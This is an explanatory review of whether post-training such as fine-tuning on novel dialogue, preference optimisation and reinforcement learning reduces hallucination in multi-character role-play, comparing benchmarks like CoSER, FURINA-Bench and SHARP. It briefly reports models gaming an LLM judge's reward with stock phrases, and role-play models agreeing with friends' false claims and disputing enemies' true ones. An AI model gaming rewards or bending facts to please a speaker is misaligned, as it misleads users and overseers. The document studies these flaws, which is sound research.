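# Does Post-Training Reduce Hallucination in Multi-Role Dialogue?

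## Multi-role dialogue, its hallucinations and the training meant to reduce them

Multi-role dialogue is a conversation in which a language model speaks as one or more named characters to other characters, often with three or more characters in total. Video games use it for computer-controlled characters, chat services use it for groups of fictional companions, and social scientists use it to simulate meetings. Each character has a *character profile*, text given to the model that describes who the character is, what it knows and how it relates to the others. A *role-play hallucination* is a reply that is false or that conflicts with the character's profile, knowledge or earlier lines, unless the role calls for the falsehood or conflict.

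In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. *Post-training* is all the training after that. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and some researchers use it to make an assistant better at playing roles. Getting better at playing roles does not necessarily make a model hallucinate less, and few studies directly measure whether it does.

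### How the characters get their lines

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and continues it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the simplest way to set up a dialogue. The prompt starts with a preamble that sets the scene, as in a play script, followed by sample dialogue in which each line begins with a name and a colon. Whatever the model writes after the next name is that character's line.

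Systems for several characters put more into the prompt. In *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of dialogues from 771 well-known books, the prompt combines a description of the scene, the character's own profile and motivation, and the profiles of the others present, followed by the conversation so far. A message can contain speech, physical action and private thought, and the software keeps each character's thoughts and motivation out of the other characters' prompts. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for building role-play tests, also lets a designer mark profile entries as private, so that the other characters receive only the public entries.

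Two speakers can simply alternate turns, but a dialogue with three or more needs a way to choose who speaks next. *Multi-Party Chat* (2023) describes two early solutions: a model that writes the next speaker's name and then the line, for every character, and a model that only names the speaker. In the murder-mystery games of *Who Speaks Next?* (2024), a language model checks whether the last speaker asked someone a question, and if so, that character has to answer. Newer systems often give the choice to a component that directs the scene. The Scene Manager in *AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can pick a speaker, change the scene, add a character or end the episode, and it gives a reason each time. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), the prompt for the same job rules out choosing whoever spoke last.

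Often one model plays every character. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes CoSER's test, in which the same model plays each character in turn while a separate model predicts the next speaker. The alternative is to use one model per role. Xu and colleagues note that earlier projects tuned a model to one or a few fixed characters, which produced strong likenesses but meant that adding a new character required retraining. Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches by having the model under test play one character and another model play all the others.

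One model can play several characters using a separate prompt for each. CoSER's software, for example, calls the same model separately for each character and gives it different information each time. By contrast, a model that writes the whole script in a single call has every character's secrets in its context at every line.

### Five errors at an inn

Suppose a model is given three characters at a coaching inn near York on a winter night in 1835. Agnes keeps the inn. Silas drives the mail coach and, according to his profile, cannot read. Dr Reeve, a well-read physician, is waiting for the snow to clear. Agnes whispers to Silas that she has hidden a stolen letter under the flour bin. Reeve is warming his hands at the fire and does not hear her. The model then writes a conversation among all three.

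**A false statement about the world** is what hallucination means outside role-play. For example, Reeve says Wellington won at Waterloo in 1805. The battle took place in 1815, an educated Englishman of the time would know that, and nothing in the profile makes Reeve careless about dates. With several characters, hallucination can also take a social form called *interactive hallucination*, in which a character's agreement or disagreement with a factual claim depends on who makes it.

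**Knowledge from outside the character's time or story.** Silas has an infected cut, and Reeve prescribes penicillin. The advice is medically sound, but penicillin will not be available for about another century. Reeve has crossed the *knowledge boundary*, the line between what a character could know and what only the model knows. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) call this boundary temporal in *CHARM*, a test with 40 real and fictional characters. They call it cross-universe when the knowledge belongs to another story, as it would if Reeve mentioned Hogwarts. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, attribute such errors to the world knowledge stored in the model.

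Han and colleagues tested whether six models answer out-of-bounds questions because they fail to notice the boundary of their character's knowledge. They first asked each model, in character, whether it knew of some out-of-bounds thing, and separately asked a concrete factual question about the same thing, with "I cannot answer" among the five options. GPT-4o correctly denied the knowledge 91.3% of the time but declined the concrete question only 18.9% of the time. In all six models, answering despite having recognised the boundary was more common than missing it. The rates may not carry over to free conversation, because offering four ready answers may make a model more likely to answer. Still, the pattern suggests that training has to change what the model does with a boundary as well as how well it detects one.

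**Use of a secret the character did not hear.** Reeve suggests looking under the flour bin. The line is accurate and fits the period, and Silas could have said it, but Reeve never heard the secret. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, explains that game software records who is present and who can hear whom, passes that record to the model, and asks for the words of one character who had access to only part of it. Zhang also measured such leaks in released models. Secrets may also leak through profiles. The Actor Model in AdaMARP receives the profiles of all the other characters along with its own, so any secret in Agnes's profile is in the prompt when the model writes Reeve's lines.

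**Contradiction of the profile or of an earlier line.** Silas contradicts his profile if he reads the letter aloud, because he is supposed to be illiterate. He contradicts an earlier line if he says he drove in from Durham, having said Leeds ten minutes before. The evidence for a contradiction depends on where the character comes from, and Wu and colleagues divide role-play hallucination accordingly. For established characters, from books or history, they look for misstatements of what the model should have learned in pretraining. For newly invented ones, they look for departures from the prompt. Silas is invented, so his illiteracy can be checked only against the prompt.

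**Speaking as someone else.** In a *role swap*, the model drops its assigned role and speaks as its conversation partner would. For example, on Silas's turn the model writes, "I have kept this inn for twenty years, Doctor," a line that fits Agnes, the innkeeper he is talking to. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023), which has seven model-driven players in the deduction game Werewolf, uses a prompt that explicitly forbids each player from pretending to be another player or the moderator.

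### Lies and mistaken beliefs

When Reeve asks Silas whether he has seen the letter, Silas falsely says no, as the scene requires. Later Reeve blames cholera on bad air. That is also false, but many physicians believed it in 1835, and if Reeve named a bacterium in the drinking water instead, he would make the penicillin error. A test that marks every untrue sentence as a hallucination would penalise the better performance in both cases.

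Researchers have separated lying from hallucination without assuming that a model has intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception by its function, as a misrepresentation that can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model cannot literally assert a falsehood in good faith or set out to deceive, but can play a character who does either. In their example, an assistant whose training data end before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as champions. The reply resembles an honest mistake, but it is still a hallucination by the definition of hallucination above, because the role of a well-informed assistant does not call for it.

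The distinction between lying in character and hallucinating matters in Werewolf, because the werewolves win by lying to the villagers. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* does not count a werewolf's claim to be a villager, or an invented accusation, as a hallucination. It does count a villager's claim to have verified another player's identity, which only the seer can do. It also counts a player's answer that names someone to kill when the moderator asked whom to protect. To prove that a lie was strategic, it proposes asking the werewolf afterwards why it lied. This proof is weak, because a model can produce a plausible motive for a mistake after making it. It is safer to compare the line with the character's goals. Silas's denial protects Agnes, but denying that he is a coachman would help nobody.

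### The training methods and the judge

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example replies. In each training example, Wang and colleagues include a whole conversation from a book but train the model only on one character's lines, using the other lines as context.

*LoRA* is a parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *Point of Order* (2025) applies parameter-efficient methods to simulated speakers in civic meetings. LoRA determines only which parameters change, so researchers can combine it with any of the other methods here.

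*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. In the inn example, the preferred reply might be one where Reeve asks where the letter went, and the rejected reply one where Reeve names the flour bin.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model generates replies, a reward function scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. Nobody has to write the ideal reply in advance, but the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly saw rewards rise while their models kept writing stock phrases that could suit almost any character (*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*).

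Those rewards came from an *LLM judge*, a language model used to score another model's replies. Researchers also use judges in testing. In one prompt from *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the judge receives a speaker's background and a single line, and must answer YES if the line contradicts the background.

A judge's prompt limits which errors it can catch. The last prompt leaves out the rest of the conversation, so a judge using it could flag Silas reading aloud but couldn't detect that Reeve never heard the whisper. Judges' scores also agree only moderately with people's. Wu and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.63 between GPT-4.1's scores and human ones on 400 samples. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o as judge reached 68.6% alignment with human preferences between models, while BLEU, a simple measure of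 the word sequences a text shares with the original dialogue, reached 75.3%. GPT-4o also rated GPT models more favourably than the human readers did, probably because judges tend to score output like their own more highly. If the same judge supplies the training reward and scores the test, a higher score may partly reflect that the model has learned to produce what that judge rewards.

### What would count as evidence

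To show that training reduced hallucination, a study has to measure the same model before and after that training. Comparing a role-play model with another company's assistant mixes the effect of training with differences in size and pretraining data. CoSER's models start from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so a before-and-after comparison isolates what role-play training adds to a working assistant, but doesn't measure the effect of post-training as a whole.

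The test should use characters the model did not train on, because otherwise a more accurate portrayal of Silas may only reflect memorisation. Wang and colleagues test on 200 conversations, taken from the last tenth of each book, and half of the conversations come from books they left out of training. But the pretraining data of the base model (the model before the training under study) may well include even those books, since they are famous. Characters invented for the test avoid this problem.

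The conversations should also have several speakers. *MPCEVAL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines multi-party conversation as having at least three. With a third speaker, a test can include a whisper that someone doesn't hear, and the model has more voices to confuse with its own. The paper also recommends separate scores for who speaks, what the line contains and whether it fits the speaker, because a single total hides the differences. This matters for hallucination because CoSER's score for character fidelity covers language style, personality and relationships as well as knowledge. A model playing the Reeve could therefore gain points for better period diction while still naming the flour bin.

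Many studies meet only part of this standard. Wang and colleagues compare models before and after training, using several speakers and unseen books, but their scores mix hallucination with other flaws. *ACTOR* (2026) applies preference learning to records of characters' behaviour over time. It tests its models on CoSER's scenes without training on CoSER's data, but the same outside model helps run the scenes and judges them. Zhang carefully isolates the case of a secret that a character has not heard, but compares only finished models. Han and colleagues do the same for time and story, but with one character at a time and no open conversation. *FURINA* reports hallucination rates in group chats, but mostly for finished models.

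*FURINA* includes one pair of related models, Llama 3.1 70B and the version that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned model scores higher than the original on CoSER's own test (59.06 against 55.49) but lower on the English part of Wu and colleagues' benchmark (9.45 against 12.34), which scores replies against those of GPT-4.1. None of these scores is a hallucination rate, and the second benchmark adds instructions on how to respond that may not suit a model trained on dialogue from novels.

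## Supervised fine-tuning on character dialogue

The most direct way to make a model better at playing roles is to collect conversations between characters and train the model to write their lines. Wang and colleagues used conversations from novels to train their CoSER models, which are a useful case because many of the conversations have more than two speakers and the researchers tested the models before and after training.

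### Turning a novel into training examples

Wang and colleagues started from the top 1,000 titles on a readers' list of best books and obtained the text of 771. Their software cuts each book at its chapter headings, then merges short pieces and splits long ones. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracts the events and conversations from each piece. If a scene runs past the end of a piece, the software carries the remainder into the next one. The process produced 29,798 conversations, averaging 13.2 lines each.

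Claude also describes each scene and what each character wants from it. A second pass fills gaps in the descriptions, with instructions not to reveal what the characters are about to say. Another step matches the different names for each character (Lord Snow is Jon Snow) and condenses what the book shows about that character into a profile.

The spoken words in these examples always come from the book, but Claude may infer the actions and private thoughts from the context. A model trained on the examples therefore learns partly from Claude's interpretation of the characters.

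Other developers have a language model write the dialogues from scratch, which also works for characters who appear in no book. Wang and colleagues argue that such data is less faithful, and point out that Higgs-Llama-3 70B, a role-play model trained on synthetic dialogue, scored 54.74 on their test against 55.49 for Llama 3.1 70B. This is weak evidence because the gap is small and the Higgs model, as its name indicates, builds on the older Llama 3.

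The software makes a separate training example for each character in a conversation, however minor, with that character's lines as the text to learn and the other lines as context. If the inn scene came from a novel, it would yield one example each for Agnes, Silas and Reeve. One pass through the data would use each line once as text to learn and twice as context.

Wang and colleagues deliberately varied the prompts, so that the other characters' profiles, a plot summary, and private thoughts each appear in half of the examples. The role-play data is about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and they mixed in the same amount of general instruction data so that the model would not lose its other abilities. They trained the model on the full mixture eight times.

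### What the loss rewards

Training lowers a number called the loss. For one example it is

loss = −Σ log p(token | the prompt and all earlier tokens),

where the sum covers only the tokens in the chosen character's lines. Lowering the loss means making the novelist's words more probable.

Every token counts equally in this sum, whether it conveys a fact or a mannerism. Suppose the novelist has Silas say, "Aye, I'm down from Leeds, and the road's a ruin." Most of the line reflects his manner of speaking, with its dialect, grumbling and single short sentence. Those features recur in many of his lines, so the model has many chances to learn them. Only "Leeds" states where he has been. If nothing in the prompt mentions Leeds, the example also trains the model to name a specific town without a source. Such invention is normal in a novel, but in a live conversation the same habit can make Silas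 say Leeds now and Durham ten minutes later.

The results fit this account of what the model learns. BLEU, which measures overlap with the original dialogue, was 4.82 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.10 for CoSER 70B. Turn length also changed. On a personality test, the CoSER models gave such brief answers, or declined so often, that Wang and colleagues added an instruction asking for honest and detailed replies. In their conference slides, they say that training on book dialogue aligns models with human-like speech patterns.

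SFT on novels might still teach a model something about the knowledge boundary. The prompt often includes information the character doesn't have, such as other characters' profiles or a plot summary, and the target reply doesn't reveal it because the novelist kept track of who knew what. But the training signal is only implicit, because the loss treats a reply where the character could have leaked something the same as any other.

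Nor does SFT show the model a bad reply. It does not specifically lower the probability of Reeve naming the flour bin, which is one reason to follow SFT with preference optimisation. Sun, Qian and Wang (2025), in *Contrastive Speaker-Aware Learning for Multi-party Dialogue Generation with LLMs*, instead build a contrast into fine-tuning itself. They mark every line with its speaker and train on multi-party conversations from an Ubuntu chat channel and from films. For each correct pairing of context and reply they construct two wrong ones. In the first, the reply comes from an unrelated conversation. In the second, a line by a different speaker replaces one line of the context. For each wrong pairing, the extra loss is

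max(0, m + p(wrong pairing) − p(right pairing)),

where p is the probability the model gives the reply in that context and m is a fixed margin.

This should make the model attend to who said what. But the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a twenty-word reply both values of p are usually close to zero. With the formula as written, the extra loss then stays near m and has little influence on training, unless the software uses logarithms or corrects for length. Sun and colleagues report gains over older dialogue systems in word overlap, diversity, fluency, coherence and informativeness, but none of these measures counts false statements or role swaps.

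### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Many researchers suspected that training a model to state unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model without instruction training. The model answered single factual questions from memory, such as where a town is, and the test involved no dialogue.

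The researchers first tested what the model already knew. They asked it each question in ten prompts with different example questions, and for each prompt collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if all of these answers were wrong, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

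The copies learned the known facts faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a copy had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set changed little. After 50 passes, when the copies had learned everything, the harm was large. Of the test questions that the original model reliably answered correctly, the copy trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% right if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

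Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves about 36.4%. The equation explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. The harm also spread beyond the kinds of fact in the training data: for seven other kinds of question, learning unknown facts still lowered accuracy, with a coefficient of −3.0.

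With early stopping, training only on the safest examples, facts the model always got right, gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it sometimes got right gave 43.6%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes this view as widely held and cites earlier work in which models learned the style of their fine-tuning data rather than its facts.

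*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two later findings about how the damage spreads. First, after a model learns a new fact, the words of that answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Second, when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it cannot answer, it imitates how its training examples responded to unfamiliar questions. So in role-play, characters who confidently invent details will teach the model to invent, while characters who admit ignorance may teach it to decline.

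It is unclear how much of this applies to character dialogue. Unlike Gekhman's questions, a dialogue prompt can supply a fact that the model never learned. CoSER's books are also famous, so the model may already know much of what their characters talk about. The risk should be higher for obscure or invented characters, and for examples whose prompts leave out the plot summary. CoSER's eight passes over its training data fall within the range where Gekhman's fine-tuned models did best, but that range came from a different model and different data.

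If fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, a developer can put them in the prompt instead. Wang and colleagues tried this by retrieving material about each character during the test. Summaries of the character's earlier experiences and past conversations helped consistently, with the largest gain for CoSER 70B, but raw passages from the book barely helped.

### CoSER on its own test

The usefulness of CoSER's before-and-after scores depends on which models its training started from. Wang and colleagues report that they started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and they include the same Instruct models in their comparison. The model card, *CoSER Models*, instead refers to "LLaMA-3.1 base models", which often means models with pretraining only. The paper is more specific, and the card may be using "base" to mean the starting models.

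After a model has played every character in a scene, GPT-4o scores the conversation separately on four qualities. For each quality, it lists the flaws and rates their severity from 1 to 5. The score starts at 100, loses five points for each point of severity, and regains 1.5 points per message because longer conversations accumulate more flaws.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | CoSER 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | CoSER 70B |
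|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity | 40.22 | 46.90 | 43.72 | 48.75 |
| Human-likeness | 45.36 | 47.23 | 45.95 | 53.33 |
| Consistency with the original scene | 54.10 | 58.61 | 57.46 | 58.66 |
| Storyline quality | 72.29 | 73.04 | 74.84 | 75.49 |
| Average | 52.99 | 56.45 | 55.49 | 59.06 |

Character fidelity, the score most closely related to hallucination, rose by 6.7 points for the small model and 5.0 for the large one. Both gains are well above the variation between repeated runs, unlike the changes in storyline quality. Wang and colleagues report similar trends for books in and out of the training data. But fidelity covers more than knowledge, so better period speech could account for much of the rise. Its parts can also conflict, since a character who accepts a friend's false claim may portray the friendship faithfully while getting a fact wrong. Researchers have measured this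 problem separately by comparing base and fine-tuned models.

GPT-4o's preferences alone do not explain the gains. When Wang and colleagues rescored seven models with two DeepSeek models as judges, CoSER 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 7.3 and 9.1 points, compared with 4.3 under GPT-4o. Human readers also preferred the tuned 8B model, giving it 4.6 out of 10 across 60 scenes and the untuned model 3.6. They rated CoSER 70B highest, at 6.8, but did not rate the untuned 70B model, so their scores can be compared before and after tuning only for the 8B model.

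Part of the gain seems to have come from the characters' private thoughts in the training data, although Claude had inferred some of them. Wang and colleagues trained a second 70B model without these thoughts and tested all the models with thoughts switched off. Llama scored 53.12, the model trained without thoughts 55.34, and the regular CoSER model 57.32.

*ACTOR* includes an example of what such scores can reflect. In a scene about the design of a dome, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had no role-play training, makes a character called Tommaso address himself by name. Later, two characters give almost the same description of a handshake. CoSER 8B avoids that repetition and has a character ask about the dome's shape, but then its conversation also drifts into general reassurance. The scene is hand-picked and the two models come from different families, so the example doesn't show that training caused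 the difference.

### The same models in FURINA-Bench

Wu and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking. FURINA-Bench, the test set they built with their FURINA tool, contains 1,459 multi-party dialogues and 7,181 points at which a model has to reply. It has 20 test characters, with five established and five newly invented ones in each of English and Chinese. The software places a test character in a scene with characters from a book. The model under test then writes one reply to a fixed conversation, whereas in CoSER's test it continues a conversation that includes its own earlier lines.

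GPT-4.1 writes a reply at the same point, then judges which of the two replies is better. It compares them in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first one. The tested model gets 3 points for a clear win, 1 for a slight win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The final score is the percentage of the maximum points, so a model that tied every comparison would score only 16.7.

| English replies | Llama 3.1 70B | CoSER 70B |
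|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | 14.62 | 11.16 |
| Factual recall | 12.01 | 10.42 |
| Reflective reasoning | 11.74 | 5.89 |
| Conversational ability | 12.48 | 9.89 |
| Preference alignment | 10.84 | 9.90 |
| Weighted average | 12.34 | 9.45 |

Chance would not readily explain Llama's lead of 2.89 points, since each average has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, but the lead is modest in practice. Llama could have gained it by tying instead of losing about one comparison in six, or by clearly winning three more in every hundred. The score also doesn't measure how bad the losing replies were, because narrow and severe losses both earn zero points.

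Wu and colleagues call the untuned model only "Llama 3.1 70B", but it is almost certainly the Instruct version, because the test depends on following detailed instructions. If so, this is a second before-and-after comparison of the same training, and the model got worse.

The reply style probably explains part of the fall. CoSER's score dropped most in reflective reasoning, which covers how well a character reasons and justifies itself. That is harder to show in the short lines from novels that the model was trained to produce. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers.

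The two tests also compare replies with different references. CoSER's judge refers to the novel's own dialogue, which suits a model that writes like a novel. FURINA-Bench compares each reply with one by GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 also picks the winner, which suits a model that writes like an assistant. Fine-tuning moved CoSER from an assistant's style towards a novel's, so it could gain on CoSER's test and lose on FURINA-Bench without any change in accuracy.

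The prompts may also matter. FURINA-Bench's prompts include reply strategies, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on novels, whereas CoSER's own test uses the kind of prompt that CoSER was trained on. CoSER 70B also picks the next speaker for every model in that test.

A real loss of ability is also possible. Context reliance, which measures whether a reply makes appropriate use of what the prompt provides, fell by almost a quarter. Unfamiliar material is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the English scenes come from 100 books on the same readers' list that Wang and colleagues used, and CoSER had probably been trained on most of them. However, context reliance doesn't measure hallucination alone. Silas would lose points for contradicting his profile, but also for a dull reply that ignored it.

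A fairer test would give both models the same prompts without reply strategies, match the length of their replies, and have people mark each false or contradictory statement. Until someone does that, FURINA-Bench is good evidence that CoSER's advantage depends on which test is used, but only weak evidence that the training increased hallucination.

### Hallucination rates, scale and thinking mode

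Wu and colleagues also estimated how often models hallucinate, mainly in the Chinese half of the test, from which they excluded both CoSER and Llama. They based the estimate on the reasons GPT-4.1 wrote when comparing two replies, and did not check the replies directly. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct searched those reasons for words related to hallucination, and the rate is the share of comparisons in which such words appeared. The rate for established characters comes from comparisons about factual recall, and the rate for invented characters comes from comparisons about context reliance.

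This method can miss errors that GPT-4.1 fails to detect or omits as too minor. It may also penalise longer replies that make more claims, since they give the judge more to criticise.

The check against human opinion is only partly reassuring. GPT-4.1's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with people's scores, which leaves about 60% of the variation in the human scores unexplained. Agreement was higher for the two qualities behind the hallucination rates, at 0.71 for context reliance and 0.66 for factual recall. However, these figures cover only the judge's scores, not the search for hallucination in its comments.

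Hallucination did not fall steadily with model size across three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, which ranged from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues suggest that training data matters more than size. That may be right, but they did not vary the training data, so their results cannot confirm it.

Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before replying. Thinking improved role-play scores. In Chinese, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.10 to 69.05. But all three sizes hallucinated more with thinking on, for both established and invented characters. Wu and colleagues switched thinking on and off in finished models without changing the weights, so their result shows the effect of using thinking mode but not whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more.

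Thinking also widened the gap between established and invented characters. In English, the smallest Qwen3 model scored about the same on both without thinking (13.46 and 13.42). With thinking, its score rose to 17.04 for established characters and fell to 10.52 for invented ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model rely more on what it learned about famous characters in pretraining and less on what the prompt provides. This would matter for Silas, whose illiteracy is recorded only in his profile.

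Across all the models in the Chinese half, higher role-play scores tended to come with lower reliability. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall role-play score, 73.38, but hallucinated relatively often. GPT-4o was reliable but scored 24.51. Wu and colleagues considered Claude 4 Sonnet in thinking mode the best balanced, with a score of 46.33. They define reliability as 100 divided by the hallucination rate, which exaggerates differences between models that rarely hallucinate: a fall from 2% to 1% adds 50 points of reliability, while a fall from 20% to 10% adds only 5. The trade-off may also be partly due to the judge, since both measures are based on GPT-4.1's comparisons. If the trade-off is real, a training method that improves role-play scores could easily increase hallucination too, and a study that reports only role-play scores would not show the increase.

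### A fine-tuned system among prompted models

Zhang and colleagues used their MPCEVAL benchmark to compare Multi-LIGHT, a system with supervised fine-tuning for group conversation, with general models such as GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received only a prompt. Each system had to choose the next speaker and write that person's message. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning because the systems also differ in other ways.

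Training for group conversation did not give Multi-LIGHT a clear lead in choosing speakers. In group problem-solving dialogues, DeepSeek-V3 most often chose someone the others had just addressed by name. A prompting method built for GPT-4 ranked highest for choosing people who had spoken often and whose earlier remarks matched the topic. Human speakers ranked highest for choosing someone who had spoken recently without being named. A higher value on these measures does not always mean a better choice, because people in real conversations do not always follow such cues.

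MPCEVAL's measure of whether a message fits its speaker has a similar limit. It calculates how close the message is in meaning to the speaker's other remarks. Over whole conversations, people scored about 0.53 and the models between 0.86 and 0.95, so characters who keep to one theme more than real people do get higher scores. The measure also doesn't check statements against the facts, the profile or what the speaker could have heard. If Reeve had spent the evening wondering aloud about the letter, his naming the flour bin would look consistent with his other remarks.

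## Fine-tuned characters that let relationships override facts

Dialogue from a novel shows a model how a character talks and whom that character tends to agree with. Harry Potter, for example, usually sides with Ron and argues with Malfoy. A model trained on many such exchanges could learn to agree or disagree depending on who is speaking, and then do the same with matters of fact. Kong, Luo and colleagues (2024) named this problem "interactive hallucination" in *SHARP* and built a test for it.

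One example comes from ChatHaruhi, a model fine-tuned for role-play. Five characters each tell the model, which is playing Harry, that dark clouds are always white. Harry agrees with Hermione, Ron and Dumbledore, hedges with Snape, and tells Malfoy that black clouds are dark. Each exchange has only two speakers, so the test doesn't cover group conversation. But because the claim stays the same while the speaker changes, the test isolates an error that matters in groups.

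### How the test works

Kong and colleagues drew the claims from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They used 472 true claims, such as that fish usually live in water, and made 481 false ones, such as "Snow is always black," by adding a negative, swapping in an opposite or giving a thing a property it lacks. They chose common sense because a base model should already know the answers and few characters would have a personal opinion about them, so few wrong replies should come from ignorance or personal opinion.

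They also added words like "usually" to true claims, to discourage neutral answers, and words like "always" to false ones. A model could therefore sort some claims by their wording alone. That might lower the error rates overall, but it wouldn't explain a difference between friends and enemies, who make the same claims.

In the Harry Potter test, the friends are Ron, Hermione and Dumbledore, and the enemies are Malfoy and Snape. Similar tests use friends and enemies from the Chinese novel *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*. Each friend or enemy says "I think", states the claim and asks whether the protagonist agrees.

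GPT-3.5 then labels the protagonist's stance as favourable, opposed or neutral. It is given the claim and the answer but not the other speaker's name, so it can't label Harry as opposed just because he is talking to Malfoy. Its labels matched a human's for 94.1% of Chinese replies and 92.3% of English ones. However, the check used only one annotator, and the replies came from a base model that wasn't playing a character. Replies in character can be harder to label. For example, when Malfoy claims that all eggs are square, Harry, played by the model Pygmalion, answers that he thinks they are all round. The label is neutral, although Harry has contradicted the claim.

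### Four scores

The sycophancy rate (SR) covers false claims and the adversary rate (AR) covers true ones:

SR = false claims the character supports or stays neutral on ÷ all false claims

AR = true claims the character rejects or stays neutral on ÷ all true claims

A neutral reply counts as a failure in both, because every claim has a right answer. The error rate (ER) counts only replies that take the wrong side:

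ER = (false claims supported + true claims rejected) ÷ all claims

The fourth score, character relationship fidelity (CRF), measures whether the errors follow the character's relationships:

CRF = (1 / N) × Σ s × (SR − AR)

The sum runs over the N characters who make claims to the protagonist, and s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. The score rises when the protagonist agrees with a friend's false claims or disputes an enemy's true ones.

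Suppose the character Silas likes Agnes and dislikes Dr Reeve. With Agnes, his SR is 30% and his AR is 15%, which contributes 30 − 15 = 15. With Reeve, his SR is 10% and his AR is 35%, which contributes −(10 − 35) = 25. His CRF is (15 + 25) / 2 = 20%.

If Silas answered every claim correctly, all his rates would be zero and so would his CRF. His CRF would also be zero if his SR and AR were the same with Agnes as with Reeve. With an SR of 40% and an AR of 20%, for example, Agnes would contribute 20 and Reeve −20. CRF therefore doesn't measure truthfulness, so readers also need ER.

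Kong and colleagues say that an ideal character would combine a low error rate (ER) with a high CRF. The formulas make that difficult because only failures can raise CRF, and neutral replies are the only failures that don't also raise ER. A character with a perfect ER and a high CRF would have to reply neutrally whenever a friend said something false or an enemy said something true.

### Loyalty in five published models

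Kong and colleagues tested five role-play models: CharacterGLM, ChatHaruhi, CharacterLLM, Neeko and Pygmalion. On English claims, the protagonists agreed with friends' false statements 8.7 percentage points more often than with enemies', and rejected enemies' true statements 14.3 points more often than friends'. In Chinese, the differences were 15.7 and 12.9 points. These figures exclude Pygmalion and *My Own Swordsman*. With both included, the differences shrink to 5.1 and 10.6 points in English and to 10.5 and 9.6 in Chinese, so the pattern remains but is only a tendency.

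The effect of relationships also varies by character, not just between friends and enemies. For each character, Kong and colleagues compared how often ChatHaruhi's Harry was sycophantic and how often he was adversarial. Hermione ranked as his favourite, followed by Ron and Dumbledore, with Malfoy and Snape almost level at the bottom. An earlier dataset in which people rated Harry's affection for each character gave the same order, except that it put Malfoy clearly below Snape.

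The ranking of the models is less secure. In English, ChatHaruhi had the highest CRF, at 20.95%, and Neeko had one of the lowest, at 2.11%. Kong and colleagues suggest that Neeko may confuse relationships because it combines all its characters in one model. But the English test has three friends and two enemies, so a character who treats all five alike has a CRF of (SR − AR) / 5 instead of zero. Neeko's SR was 11.85% and its AR 76.57%, so without any loyalty its CRF would have been about −13%. Its actual score was 15 points higher. By the same calculation, ChatHaruhi scored 14 to 18 points higher than it would have without loyalty, depending on which of two published ARs is right. The two models may therefore be about equally loyal, with Neeko more contrary towards everyone.

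Pygmalion's CRF of 1.89% was slightly below the value expected under equal treatment. Its training conversations were between a user and a single character, so they contained few friendships or feuds to imitate. This fits the idea that models learn loyalty from dialogue between characters.

### The published models and their base models

We can tell whether training caused these errors by comparing them with the base models' answers to the same claims. Kong and colleagues reported the following rates, in percent, for models before and after role-play training.

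| Base model → role-play model | SR | AR | ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM → CharacterGLM (Chinese) | 13.31 → 21.04 | 31.78 → 23.62 | 7.66 → 18.25 |
| ChatGLM2 → ChatHaruhi (Chinese) | 17.88 → 17.74 | 41.31 → 21.43 | 5.88 → 26.37 |
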